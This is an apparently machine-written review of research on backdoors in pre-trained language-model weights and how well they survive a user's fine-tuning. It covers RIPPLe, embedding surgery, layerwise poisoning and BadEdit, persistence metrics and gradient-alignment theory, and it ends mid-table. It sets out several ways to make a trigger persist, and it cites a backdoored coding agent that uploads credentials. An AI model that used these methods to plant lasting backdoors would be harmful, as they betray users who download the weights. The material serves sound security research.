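# Backdoors written into pre-trained weights and whether they survive fine-tuning

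## What a backdoor in pre-trained weights is and how its survival is measured

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model give an output an attacker chose when a certain word, phrase or pattern (the trigger) appears in the input. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. The rule is stored in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone who publishes weights can put a backdoor in them first. People who download the weights usually train the model further on their own data, which changes the weights, and since 2020 researchers have studied whether backdoors survive this fine-tuning.

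*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) gives an example of a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave one complaint about a "lifeless movie" a 0.10% chance of being positive. With the meaningless string "cf" inserted before "lifeless", it gave the same review a 100% chance.

### Downloaded weights and what users do with them

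Language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, a developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights to improve its predictions of missing or upcoming words. In fine-tuning, someone trains those weights further on a smaller dataset for a particular job, such as filtering spam. Pre-training is very expensive and fine-tuning is fairly cheap, so most people who want a spam filter download pre-trained weights and fine-tune them.

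*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, on 28 February 2026. Most attract little attention. Of the 967,002 that were about six months old or more and at least 300 MiB in size, only 66,909 had two or more likes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2.2 billion downloads from the site between June 2020 and August 2025 and found a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress or repackage other people's base models and publish the results. Developers with no affiliation accounted for 38.7% of downloads over the whole period, excluding downloads of models more than a year old. The weights a user downloads may well have come through intermediaries the user knows nothing about.

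The kind of model people download has changed over those years, and the research on backdoors has changed with it. An encoder model, such as Google's BERT, turns a text into a list of numbers called a representation, which a small added classifier uses to label the text. Before late 2022, text encoders made up 76.8% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues tracked, and the first papers on poisoned language-model weights accordingly attacked BERT. A generative model, such as GPT-2 or Llama, continues a text and can do many tasks, as long as the user can phrase them as something to continue.

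A generative model can often do a new task without further training. The user prompts it with only the request (zero-shot use) or adds a few solved examples (few-shot use). Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on a broad collection of instructions with suitable answers, makes a model better at doing what a prompt asks. An attacker who releases a generative model therefore has to plan for some users who leave the weights unchanged and others who change them a great deal.

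Users who fine-tune a model can update every weight (full fine-tuning) or use a method that needs less compute, such as LoRA. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for LoRA as W′ = W + AB, where W is a frozen d × k weight matrix, and A (d × r) and B (r × k) are the matrices being trained. Because r is small, the user trains far fewer numbers, for example 65,536 instead of about 16.8 million when d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8. Anything an attacker wrote into W is still there afterwards, although AB may offset its effect.

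### An attacker who acts once

The scenario goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which studied image classifiers. Gu et al. built a classifier for US traffic signs that mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed limit sign. They then retrained a backdoored US model on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might, and its accuracy was still 25% lower on average when the trigger was in the picture. Their threat model allows the user to check a downloaded model's accuracy before adapting it, but this does little to detect a backdoor because ordinary test images contain no trigger.

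For language models the sequence is much the same. The attacker starts from a clean pre-trained model, alters its weights and publishes them. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the attacker could present the result as a mirror of a well-known model or as a version specialised for the user's field. The user then fine-tunes the model, choosing the data, learning rate, optimiser and number of training steps without the attacker's influence. Once the user has a working system, the attacker sends it an input containing the trigger.

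The clean weights are θ, the altered weights are θ_P, and FT is whatever training the user does. The attacker publishes θ_P, but the backdoor has to work in FT(θ_P), which the attacker can't adjust. That model has to give the attacker's chosen output on triggered inputs. It also has to do about as well on clean inputs as FT(θ), the model the user would have had from the clean weights, or the user may notice a problem and discard it.

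Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows beforehand. Kurita and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the training settings, and they test two assumptions about data. In the first, the attacker has the user's own dataset, which is realistic when users fine-tune on public benchmarks. In the second, the attacker has only proxy data from a similar task, such as Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops when the user's data are film reviews.

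Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, state a stricter rule, under which the attacker has no access to the user's data and cannot anticipate the later training at all. Their main experiments do not fully follow this rule. The attacker poisons the model with SST-2, a standard set of short film-review texts labelled positive or negative, and the user first fine-tunes on clean SST-2. The paper presents this as the worst case for the attacker, since the clean examples bear directly on the task under attack, but it also means that the attacker has the user's dataset. The second round of fine-tuning uses programming and arithmetic problems, but in the main comparison the user mixes clean SST-2 examples back in.

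### Poisoned data, poisoned training and edited weights

Gu and colleagues noted that a malicious trainer could add bad examples to the training data, change the settings of the training algorithm, or set the network's parameters "by hand". Later work on language models has not always distinguished between these methods, but studying whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning requires doing so.

One way to create a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds examples with a trigger and a wrong label to a dataset, and someone else unknowingly creates the backdoor by training a model on it in the ordinary way. This is data poisoning in the strict sense, in which the attacker never handles the weights.

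An attacker can also build a poisoned dataset, train the model on it in private, and release the resulting weights, so the user never sees the poisoned examples. Unlike someone who only supplies data, this attacker can change the training objective, for instance by adding a term meant to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning.

In weight editing, the remaining route, the attacker picks certain weight matrices in the model, calculates a change that should tie the trigger to the chosen output, and adds that change to the matrices. The calculation uses a few examples, but the model is not trained on them. Releasing weights altered by either training or editing counts as weight poisoning.

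RIPPLe, the method of Kurita and colleagues, is mostly poisoned training, though one optional component overwrites the trigger words' entries in the model's vocabulary table before training starts. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) also proposes a poisoned-training method, and describes its released weights as the product of re-training on a poisoned dataset. Of the three methods, *BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the one that edits the weights.

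Some papers classify these methods differently. Cui and colleagues group RIPPLe and layerwise poisoning with BadEdit under strategies based on "weight-editing". A survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, describes RIPPLe and layerwise poisoning as "directly manipulating pre-trained weights" and contrasts them with poisoning a training set. This wording is understandable, since the attacker hands over altered weights in each case, but a reader who takes it literally will credit editing with results that came from training. The BadEdit paper correctly describes earlier weight poisoning as fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset.

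"BadNet" is the baseline that all of these papers try to beat. In the language-model papers, it means weights that the experimenters trained on poisoned examples, with nothing added to make the backdoor last, although the name, which comes from the 2017 work on images, suggests data poisoning. Kurita and colleagues train on what they call the raw poison loss. In their work on layerwise poisoning, Li and colleagues say they modified BadNet to provide poisoned weights for further fine-tuning. So when a new method outlasts BadNet, it has outlasted plain poisoned training. The experiment doesn't test an attacker who could only supply data.

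BadNet also differs from one paper to the next in the trigger, the share of poisoned examples and, above all, the amount of training data. In the BadEdit paper, Li and colleagues applied it to GPT2-XL, a generative model with 1.5 billion weights. The model gave the attacker's output on 73.65% of triggered inputs after training on 15 examples, and on 99.37% after training on the full set of 67,349. Their main comparison uses the 15-example version.

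### Attack success rate, clean accuracy and persistence

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Papers also report clean accuracy, the share of inputs without a trigger that the model gets right. Where one class is much rarer than another, they often replace accuracy with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Neither number means much without the other. On a spam-detection task, Kurita and colleagues found that BadNet got 97.1% of triggered spam past the filter after fine-tuning, but the clean F1 score dropped from 99.0 to 41.0, too low for anyone to keep using the filter.

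Persistence measures how well a backdoor survives. Cui and colleagues define it as the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning divided by the rate before it. Clean fine-tuning is training by the user on data that contain no trigger. If a backdoor works on 80% of triggered inputs at release and on 20% after the user's training, its persistence is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The early papers mostly give only the rate after fine-tuning, so their tables show how strong a backdoor was at the end but not how much of it the training removed.

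Persistence is a ratio, so it doesn't show the rate a backdoor started from. A backdoor that goes from 10% to 9% has a persistence of 90%, while one that goes from 100% to 60% has a persistence of only 60%, even though it is more dangerous. Reporting the rates before and after fine-tuning easily fixes this.

A model with no backdoor can also have an attack success rate well above zero. Suppose the task is to label reviews positive or negative, the attacker's target is "negative", and the test set has 500 reviews of each kind. The experimenter adds the trigger to all 1,000. A perfectly accurate model that is unaffected by the trigger labels the 500 negative reviews negative, so its attack success rate over all inputs is 50%. After fine-tuning on clean data, it will still score 50%, which gives a persistence of 100% even though the model never had a backdoor.

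The early papers avoid most of this with a measure that they call the label flip rate. It counts only inputs whose true label is not the target:

label flip rate = (non-target inputs that the model labels as the target) ÷ (all non-target inputs)

With the 500 negative reviews excluded, the perfect clean model in the example scores 0%. A real clean model scores slightly higher because it makes ordinary mistakes. Kurita and colleagues measured 4.2% for an unpoisoned model on sentiment, 7.3% on toxic-language detection and 0.4% on spam. Li and colleagues, using different training settings, measured 8.9% and 8.6% on two sets of film reviews, so most of their 12.0% BadNet result on the first set is ordinary error.

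Subtracting the clean model's rate from both figures before dividing corrects such errors. If a clean model scores 10%, the backdoor that fell from 80% to 20% has gone from 70 points above the clean model to 10, so about 14% of the effect survives, not 25%. For the imaginary backdoor at 50%, the result is zero divided by zero, which is appropriately undefined because there was no effect to persist.

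Zhao and colleagues treat attack success rate and label flip rate as the same quantity. They often are, but it depends on which inputs are in the denominator, and papers do not always specify these. The clean model's score sometimes shows which inputs were counted. In Li and colleagues' BadEdit paper, the unmodified GPT2-XL with few-shot prompts labels 86.12% of clean SST-2 reviews correctly, so it must label more than a third of them negative. Yet its attack success rate with "negative" as the target is only 0.46%, so Li and colleagues almost certainly excluded reviews that were already negative.

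Cui and colleagues' results can't be checked this way, because their table leaves the attack success rate of the backdoor-free model blank. On a small Llama model, BadEdit's success rate is 49% before clean fine-tuning, 53% after the first round and 55% after the second. The paper reports a persistence of 100% both times, although the ratios to the starting rate are 108% and 112%. The other attacks in the table try to make the model output a refusal sentence. A clean model would almost never refuse when asked about a film, so a rate near 50% for those attacks would be real evidence of a backdoor. For BadEdit, Cui and colleagues say they followed the original set-up, where the target on SST-2 is the label "negative". About half of the reviews in SST-2 are negative anyway. If the count included those, a model without a working backdoor would also score about 50% before and after fine-tuning.

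## Why clean fine-tuning erases some backdoors and spares others

Clean fine-tuning data contain no trigger, so training on them never corrects the model's response to one. Any harm to the backdoor is a side effect of learning the user's task. Kurita and colleagues treat this as a case of catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989. A network that learns a new task often loses an old one, and here the old task is the attacker's.

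*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures forgetting as the sum of squared differences between a model's outputs on the old task's inputs before and after new training. For a backdoor, those inputs are the ones with a trigger. Whether clean fine-tuning changes the outputs on them depends on how the weight changes that suit the clean data relate to the weights that the backdoor uses.

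### One step of clean training

Let L_P be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's output on triggered inputs, and let L_FT be the loss on the user's clean data. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η∇L_FT. For a small step, Kurita and colleagues give the effect on the backdoor's loss as

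change in L_P ≈ −η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The dot stands for an inner product: multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the results.

Suppose a model has two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a backdoor gradient of (1, 0). If the clean gradient is (−2, 1), the two gradients are opposed. Their inner product is −2, so the step raises the backdoor's loss by 0.2, and enough steps like this erase the backdoor. If the clean gradient is (0, 1), the two are perpendicular and the backdoor's loss does not change. If it is (2, 1), they are aligned and the loss falls by 0.2, so the user strengthens the backdoor without seeing its trigger.

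*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) restricts each update to directions perpendicular to the gradients of an earlier task's outputs, so that a network can learn something new while its old predictions hardly change. A backdoor gets the same protection if the user's updates happen to be perpendicular to its gradients. Zhu and colleagues conclude that to remove a backdoor completely and harm nothing else, the updates must point directly opposite to the change that created it and be perpendicular to the clean task. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't easily choose such updates.

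Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested how well this explanation predicts whether a backdoor survives. They trained a backdoor into coding agents, which are language models that repair software by issuing commands. The backdoor made the agent upload a credentials file when it read a certain comment in the code. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% on models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. In all three models, the clean and backdoor gradients were opposed at release, as the formula predicts.

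Zhan and colleagues then built variants of a backdoored model that started with about the same backdoor loss but differed in how well the two gradients agreed. Variants with better agreement generally kept a higher success rate after fine-tuning. They also varied the initial loss while keeping the gradients close to perpendicular. After fine-tuning, the success rate was 23% for the backdoors with the highest initial loss and as high as 95% for those with the lowest. A backdoor with a lower loss at release can apparently degrade more before it fails. These experiments separated the two factors only approximately, since gradient agreement and initial loss depend on the same weights.

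A comparison by Cui and colleagues fits the formula less neatly. They measured the cosine similarity of the clean and backdoor gradients, which runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (aligned), for two backdoors that both began at 100%. After clean fine-tuning, the backdoor with a similarity of 0.60 stayed at 100%, and the one with 0.20 fell to 70%. By the formula, the second backdoor should have become stronger, because its similarity was positive. One possible reason it weakened is that Cui and colleagues define the similarity on gradients with respect to the final layer's representations, not the weights, and the two similarities can differ in sign. Their theoretical bound on the backdoor's loss also contains a term that grows with the square of the distance the weights move, and better alignment does not reduce that term.

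Squared terms matter for backdoors because an attacker normally trains until the backdoor's loss and its gradient are both almost zero. The inner product is then tiny whichever way the clean gradient points, and the outcome depends on curvature, meaning how sharply the backdoor's loss rises as the weights move away. The backdoor in the 7-billion-weight agent had a loss of at most about 0.00002 at release, going by the strength score that Zhan and colleagues report, but it still lost four-fifths of its success rate. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that in deep networks the gradients of a new task tend to line up with the directions in which the old task's loss curves most, and that this amplifies forgetting thousands of times. So a backdoor can fade even where the first-order formula predicts no change. Zhan and colleagues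 likewise caution that their analysis is local and doesn't predict a whole training run.

### A single layer as a memory

The formula doesn't explain why two gradients would be opposed or perpendicular. We can see why in a single linear layer, a matrix W that turns an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. Suppose the attacker has set W so that the trigger's key k_t produces a value that leads to the attacker's output. The user then trains on a clean input with key k_c. Both keys have length 1.

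As *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) derives, the gradient for such a layer is always an error vector multiplied by the input. Gradient descent on the clean example therefore changes W by d k_cᵀ, where d is some vector and k_cᵀ is the clean key written as a row. The outputs become:

- for the clean key: (W + d k_cᵀ) k_c = W k_c + d
- for the trigger's key: (W + d k_cᵀ) k_t = W k_t + (k_c · k_t) d

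Training has moved the clean output by d and the trigger's output by d times the overlap of the two keys, so the trigger's output moves by 0.05 d when the overlap is 0.05 and by 0.6 d when it is 0.6. If the attacker's label leads by a margin of 1 and a full shift of d would cut that margin by 1.5, the margin falls to 0.925 with the smaller overlap and to 0.1 with the larger one.

Here, the inner product from the previous formula is the overlap of the two keys multiplied by the overlap of the two error vectors, which describe how each loss changes with the layer's output. Clean training harms the backdoor only if the keys overlap and the error vectors point in conflicting directions.

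This is why rare triggers last and common words don't. The clearest case is the vocabulary table, where a model looks up a vector for each word. The table works like a linear layer in which every word has its own key, perpendicular to all the others. If the string "cf" never occurs in the user's data, a BERT classifier's training sends no gradient to its entry, and the entry stays as the attacker left it. The entry for "the" changes with nearly every batch. Kurita and colleagues chose rare triggers partly for this reason. (A common word would also set off the backdoor on ordinary text, where someone might notice.)

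### What the example leaves out

Above the vocabulary table, a model mixes each word with the words around it. The key that a higher layer receives for "cf" in a film review therefore depends partly on the review, so the overlap there is no longer zero. A real model also has many layers, and full fine-tuning changes them all together.

If fine-tuning changes the layers below the backdoor, the trigger produces a different key. If the new key has an overlap of 0.5 with the old one, the layer returns only half of the stored value, even though the weights that hold it are unchanged. If the layers above change, the stored value comes out intact, but the rest of the model no longer turns it into the attacker's label. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this with edited facts, where training only the layers without edits erased more of the edited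 facts than training every layer.

The example also has a single clean key, while a real dataset has many. If there are 100 clean keys, all perpendicular to one another and each with an overlap of only 0.1 with the trigger's key, together they completely span the direction of the trigger's key, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. If training moves all 100 outputs by the same d, the trigger's output moves by 100 × 0.1 d, or 10 d. If the 100 movements point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, but what remains is still about as large as a single d. Methods for protecting an old task therefore have to consider all of its inputs jointly, and the work that *TRGP* (2022) builds on keeps updates perpendicular to the whole subspace that those inputs span. BERT's base version represents each word with 768 numbers, and the SST-2 training set has 67,349 examples, so clean training may leave no direction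 entirely untouched.

More varied data could therefore weaken a backdoor more than extra passes over the same data. Zhan and colleagues found some evidence for this. Another 3,100 steps on the original data took their 7-billion-weight agent from 20% to 17%, while 3,100 steps on new examples took it from 17% to 2%. The new examples were also failed attempts at repairs, whereas the original ones were successful, so novelty may not be the whole explanation.

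Finally, most users train with Adam or a variant of it rather than plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients, so a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients. Under Adam, gradients close to zero therefore protect a backdoor much less than gradients of exactly zero.

Rescaling can even create interference between perpendicular keys. For example, the clean key (0.8, 0.6) and the trigger's key (0.6, −0.8) have an overlap of zero. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each gradient, so it updates the weights as if the clean key were (1, 1). The overlap of (1, 1) with the clean key is 1.4 and with the trigger's key is −0.2. The trigger's output therefore moves about a seventh as much as the clean one, whereas plain gradient descent would not have moved it.

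### Learning rate and weight decay

A higher learning rate makes every step longer. Raising it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ multiplies the first-order effect of a step by 2.5 and the squared term by 6.25. When Kurita and colleagues made this change against their strongest version of RIPPLe, the label flip rate dropped from 100% to 65.0%. Cutting the batch size from 32 to 8, which quadruples the number of steps over the same data, lowered it only to 99.7%. Step length seems to have mattered more than the number of steps in this test, though each figure comes from one dataset and one setting.

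Zhan and colleagues also trained the agents further after clean fine-tuning, using reinforcement learning that rewards successful repairs. In their main test, the attack success rate changed by no more than two percentage points, and they conclude that this kind of training tends to preserve whatever backdoor is left. But the backdoor might have survived training on almost any objective, because the weights could move only about a two-thousandth as far as in the fine-tuning. Under Adam, a weight moves by at most roughly the learning rate η per step, so η times the number of steps is a rough ceiling on its total movement. That ceiling was 0.15 in the fine-tuning (3,000 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁵) and at most 0.000075 in the reinforcement learning (150 steps at up to 5 × 10⁻⁷).

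A high enough learning rate could remove the backdoor, but it may also remove the model's other abilities. *When the World Lies* (2026) measured this trade-off in world models, which predict the results of an agent's actions, rather than in language models. After clean fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, an agent trained with the poisoned world model scored 952 normally and 17 with the trigger present. At 3 × 10⁻³, the trigger no longer lowered the score, which was 648 normally and 670 with the trigger. With an unpoisoned world model, the same increase in learning rate cut the normal score from 957 to 156.

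Weight decay shrinks weights that the user's task doesn't need, but at ordinary settings it is far too slow to remove a backdoor. AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. With η at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and λ at 0.01, the multiplier is 1 − 0.0000002. After 10,000 steps, a weight that receives no gradient has shrunk by about 0.2%, and halving it would take some 3.5 million steps. (Some older set-ups add the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it, which can shrink such a weight much faster.) Kurita and colleagues found that weight decay left their flip rate at 100%, but they set λ to 10⁻⁵, a thousand times lower than in this calculation, so decay could hardly have changed the result.

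### What LoRA can counteract

LoRA freezes the weights W and trains an addition AB, so the layer's output for the trigger's key k_t is W k_t + AB k_t. The W k_t term still contributes whatever the attacker stored in W, so if the user detaches AB, the backdoor returns at full strength.

A LoRA update could in principle cancel the backdoor exactly. In the memory example, the attacker adds v k_tᵀ to W to store a value v, and a rank-1 LoRA update, the smallest possible, can hold −v k_tᵀ. The obstacle is the clean data rather than the small size of the LoRA matrices. The data contain no trigger, so the user's training has no gradient that leads specifically to this update.

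Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, also reject the common view that low rank is the main problem. They study another way for LoRA to suppress a backdoor, in which the update favours the correct label so strongly that the trigger can't outweigh it. For a single linear classifier, they prove that this happens whenever the factor s that scales the update is larger than

s* = ρ_bd ÷ (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × (σ_pre ÷ σ_Δ)

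Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest factors by which the original weights and the update can stretch an input. ρ_bd is the backdoor's strength, ρ_cl is the update's support for the correct label on clean input, and ρ_tr is a limit on how much the trigger can disturb that support. If ρ_bd is 0.2, ρ_cl − ρ_tr is 0.4 and σ_pre is 20 times σ_Δ, then s must exceed 10.

Luong and Chen found that σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre in every layer of their BERT and RoBERTa models, which makes the threshold hard to reach. They attribute this partly to the poisoned model already being able to do much of the user's task. One BERT model, poisoned using a similar dataset, scored 86% on that task before any fine-tuning, so LoRA had little left to learn and made only small changes. Reaching the threshold guarantees suppression but isn't necessary for it, so a smaller update may still suppress a weak backdoor.

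Luong and Chen expect full fine-tuning to erase more than LoRA does, because it can overwrite the poisoned weights. That is plausible but does not always hold. On the generative model GPT-J, Cheng and colleagues found that LoRA erased more edits made with MEMIT, a common editing method, than full fine-tuning did.

### Three routes to survival

In the memory example, the damage from a clean step depends on how much the keys overlap, how much the errors disagree and how large the step is at the layer in question. An attacker can protect the backdoor, at least to first order, by making any one of these small enough.

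The simplest way to help a backdoor survive clean fine-tuning is to choose a trigger whose keys overlap little with those of the user's data. Rare strings are the obvious candidates, but the attacker may never see that data. A change can be nearly perpendicular to the directions that the model's knowledge depended on at release and still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues found that edits by AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to such perpendicular directions, faded more than MEMIT's. They suggest that fine-tuning can freely change the weights in those directions because the model's existing knowledge doesn't depend on them.

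When overlap is unavoidable, the attacker can try to keep steps that help the user's task from increasing the backdoor's loss. RIPPLe does this by penalizing conflict between the gradients of the backdoor's loss and the user's loss. The attacker has to estimate the user's gradient, often from proxy data, and an estimate made at release may become less accurate as fine-tuning changes the weights.

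The remaining way to make a backdoor survive fine-tuning is to put it in weights that training barely changes. Layerwise poisoning targets the lower layers for this reason, and the weights that LoRA freezes are the extreme case because they don't change at all. However, changes elsewhere in the model can disable a backdoor whose own weights stay the same, as Cheng and colleagues observed with edited facts.

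None of these routes requires the attacker to edit the weights directly. The fine-tuned model, FT(θ_P), depends only on the published weights and the user's training, so if poisoned training and weight editing produced the same θ_P, the backdoor would be equally likely to survive. Editing may still be better at finding weights that last, but that would have to be tested, and training can find them too. Zhan and colleagues gave their 7-billion-weight agent further training before release to lower the backdoor's loss and bring its gradient into line with clean training. After the same clean fine-tuning, its attack success rate was 74%, compared with 20% without the extra training.

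## RIPPLe and the case for avoiding conflict with later training

To first order, a step of clean training harms a backdoor only when the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor's loss conflict. Kurita and colleagues designed RIPPLe, short for Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning, to find weights where these gradients don't conflict.

### One optimisation inside another

The attacker wants to publish weights that have a low backdoor loss after the user has finished training:

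θ_P = arg min L_P(FT(θ))

The weights θ_P are the starting point θ from which the user's training ends with the lowest backdoor loss. FT itself minimises the clean loss L_FT, so the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem that contains another. Ordinary gradient descent can't do this directly. To evaluate a single candidate θ, the attacker would have to carry out a whole fine-tuning run, which on SST-2 takes about 6,300 steps (three passes over 67,349 examples in batches of 32). To improve the candidate, the attacker would also need to know how each starting weight affects the result of all those steps. The attacker doesn't know the user's learning rate or optimiser either, so even the trial run would be a guess at the user's training.

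BadNet avoids the problem by minimising L_P(θ) and ignoring what the user does next. Kurita and colleagues point out that this can go wrong in two ways: fine-tuning may overwrite the backdoor, and the poisoned training may make the model worse at the user's task. RIPPLe also trains on poisoned examples, but it adds a penalty to the loss:

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

The penalty is above zero only when the inner product is negative. In the earlier two-weight example, the backdoor's gradient was (1, 0). A clean gradient of (−2, 1) gives an inner product of −2. With λ at 0.1, the value in most of the experiments, the penalty is 0.2. Clean gradients of (0, 1) and (2, 1) give inner products of 0 and 2, so there is no penalty. RIPPLe therefore discourages conflict between the gradients but, unlike the later method of Cui and colleagues, doesn't reward agreement.

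Likewise, a step of poisoned training changes the clean loss by about −η times the same inner product, so weights that avoid conflict should preserve performance on the user's task as well as the backdoor.

Kurita and colleagues estimated the clean gradient, ∇L_FT, from proxy data where necessary. They also treated it as a constant when minimising the penalty, although an exact calculation would account for how both gradients change with the weights. They found in preliminary tests that this simplification did no harm.

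The penalty also disappears as the backdoor's gradient approaches zero, even if the two gradients still point in opposite directions. It therefore probably has most of its effect early in training, by influencing which solution training reaches.

### Embedding surgery

The second component, embedding surgery, changes the model's vocabulary table. A trigger like "cf" starts with a vector (an embedding) that has little to do with the attacker's label. Embedding surgery replaces it with the average of the vectors for ten words closely tied to that label, using vectors from a model fine-tuned on clean data. For positive film reviews, these words included "great", "excellent" and "wonderful". RIPPLe then starts from a model in which the trigger's vector already resembles those of positive words. Kurita and colleagues call the combined method RIPPLES.

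The trigger can be a real name instead of a meaningless string. With the names of five technology companies as triggers, including Airbnb and Nvidia, RIPPLES flipped the predicted label for 100% of negative reviews and kept a clean accuracy of 92%.

Rarity may also matter less than Kurita and colleagues assumed when they relied on it to protect the new vector. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) used a different kind of backdoor and tested nine trigger words that appeared between 128 and 40,124 times in the user's data. For each word, the paper reports how many copies it took, on average, to change the model's answer after fine-tuning. The most common word, "the", took 1.72 copies, fewer than any of the rarer words. In a second test, on product reviews, "great" took 8.40 copies and "bad" took 14.8, but "can" took only 2.13. A trigger that matters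 to the user's task seems to fade faster than one that is just common. This is compatible with the inner-product account, since training on reviews pushes the vector for "great" in a consistent direction, and there is no obvious reason it would do the same for "the".

### Results with gentle fine-tuning

Kurita and colleagues tested BadNet, RIPPLe and RIPPLES on BERT with three tasks. The user fine-tuned on SST-2 for sentiment, OffensEval for toxic language or Enron emails for spam. The attacker had either the same dataset or a proxy, which was IMDb, Yelp or Amazon reviews for sentiment, Jigsaw or Twitter for toxicity, and Lingspam for spam. The target labels were "positive", "non-toxic" and "non-spam". The number of trigger words in each test input depended on the average length of the texts. Inputs contained one trigger word for sentiment (about 11 words per text), three for toxicity (about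 32) and 30 for spam (about 328). The user trained for three passes over the data at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 32.

On SST-2, BadNet, RIPPLe and RIPPLES all had a label flip rate of 100% when the attacker used SST-2, Yelp or Amazon data. With IMDb as the proxy, the rate was 14.5% for BadNet, 99.8% for RIPPLe and 100% for RIPPLES. Plain poisoned training (BadNet) was therefore enough for the backdoor to survive this fine-tuning in three of the four cases.

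The gap on IMDb is the best result for the penalty, but it may not show forgetting. The BadNet model had a clean accuracy of just 83.1%, compared with 92.9% for a clean BERT. It got 16.9% of ordinary reviews wrong, so its flip rate of 14.5% could be ordinary error with no backdoor. Without a flip rate from before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether the backdoor ever worked.

The amount of training may have differed too. In the appendix, Kurita and colleagues list 1,250 steps of poisoned training for BadNet and 5,000 for RIPPLe, although their text gives BadNet's limit as 5,000. If the list is right, the BadNet baseline had a quarter as much training as RIPPLe. That could matter a good deal, because Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors with a lower loss at release survived better.

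Results for XLNet, a pre-trained model that people fine-tune much like BERT, support RIPPLe but also suggest that the IMDb failure was partly chance. This time BadNet reached 94.9% with IMDb data but only 50.5% with Yelp data. RIPPLe scored at least 97.2% in all four cases. So RIPPLe avoided BadNet's occasional failures in both models, but it isn't clear what caused those failures.

The differences between methods were more consistent on toxicity. With the user's own data, all three scored at least 99.2%. With Jigsaw as the proxy, BadNet reached 74.2%, RIPPLe 80.4% and RIPPLES 96.7%. With Twitter as the proxy, the figures were 79.5%, 87.1% and 100%. RIPPLe's penalty therefore added 6 to 8 points over BadNet, and the surgery in RIPPLES added another 13 to 16.

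RIPPLe also usually hurt performance on the user's task less than BadNet did. With SST-2 data, for instance, clean accuracy was 93.1% for RIPPLe and 91.5% for BadNet. Kurita and colleagues report that this advantage held on every task, but with Jigsaw data BadNet had the higher clean F1 score, 81.2 compared with RIPPLe's 79.4.

### Spam

RIPPLe failed on spam when the attacker had the user's own data, with a flip rate of 0.4%, the same as a clean model's. In the same setting, RIPPLES reached 57.8% with a clean F1 score of 98.8, compared with 99.0 for the clean model. When the attacker used Lingspam as a proxy instead, RIPPLe reached 24.5% and RIPPLES 60.5%, but their clean F1 scores were only 68.1 and 68.8, so a user would probably have rejected either filter.

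BadNet's flip rates of about 97% came with a clean F1 score of only 41.0, which averages separate scores for spam and non-spam. A filter that let every email through would have a flip rate of 100%, and its average F1 could not exceed 50 because its score for spam would be zero. BadNet may simply have produced a filter that passed nearly everything.

Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is hard to disguise because it contains strong signals, like repeated offers of quick money. The penalty also kept the model from learning the backdoor at all at the usual λ of 0.1, so they cut λ to 0.00001. They chose this value using held-out Enron emails, so even the Lingspam results relied on some of the user's data.

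In their work on layerwise poisoning, Li and colleagues repeated the spam test with one trigger per email and got a different result. With Enron data for both poisoning and fine-tuning, BadNet had a flip rate of 33.6% and a clean F1 of 98.2, while RIPPLe had 20.4% and 98.6. So plain poisoned training can leave a spam filter working, and in this test it also preserved more of the backdoor than RIPPLe did.

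### Results with harder fine-tuning

Kurita and colleagues then raised the user's learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and cut the batch size to 8. Together, these changes let the weights move up to ten times as far over the same number of passes over the data. These are still normal settings. Li and colleagues say learning rates for BERT usually range from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The table gives the label flip rates on SST-2 under the harder settings, in percent. A clean BERT scored 6.3%.

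| Method | SST-2 data | IMDb proxy | Yelp proxy | Amazon proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 39.5 | 10.3 | 25.5 | 14.7 |
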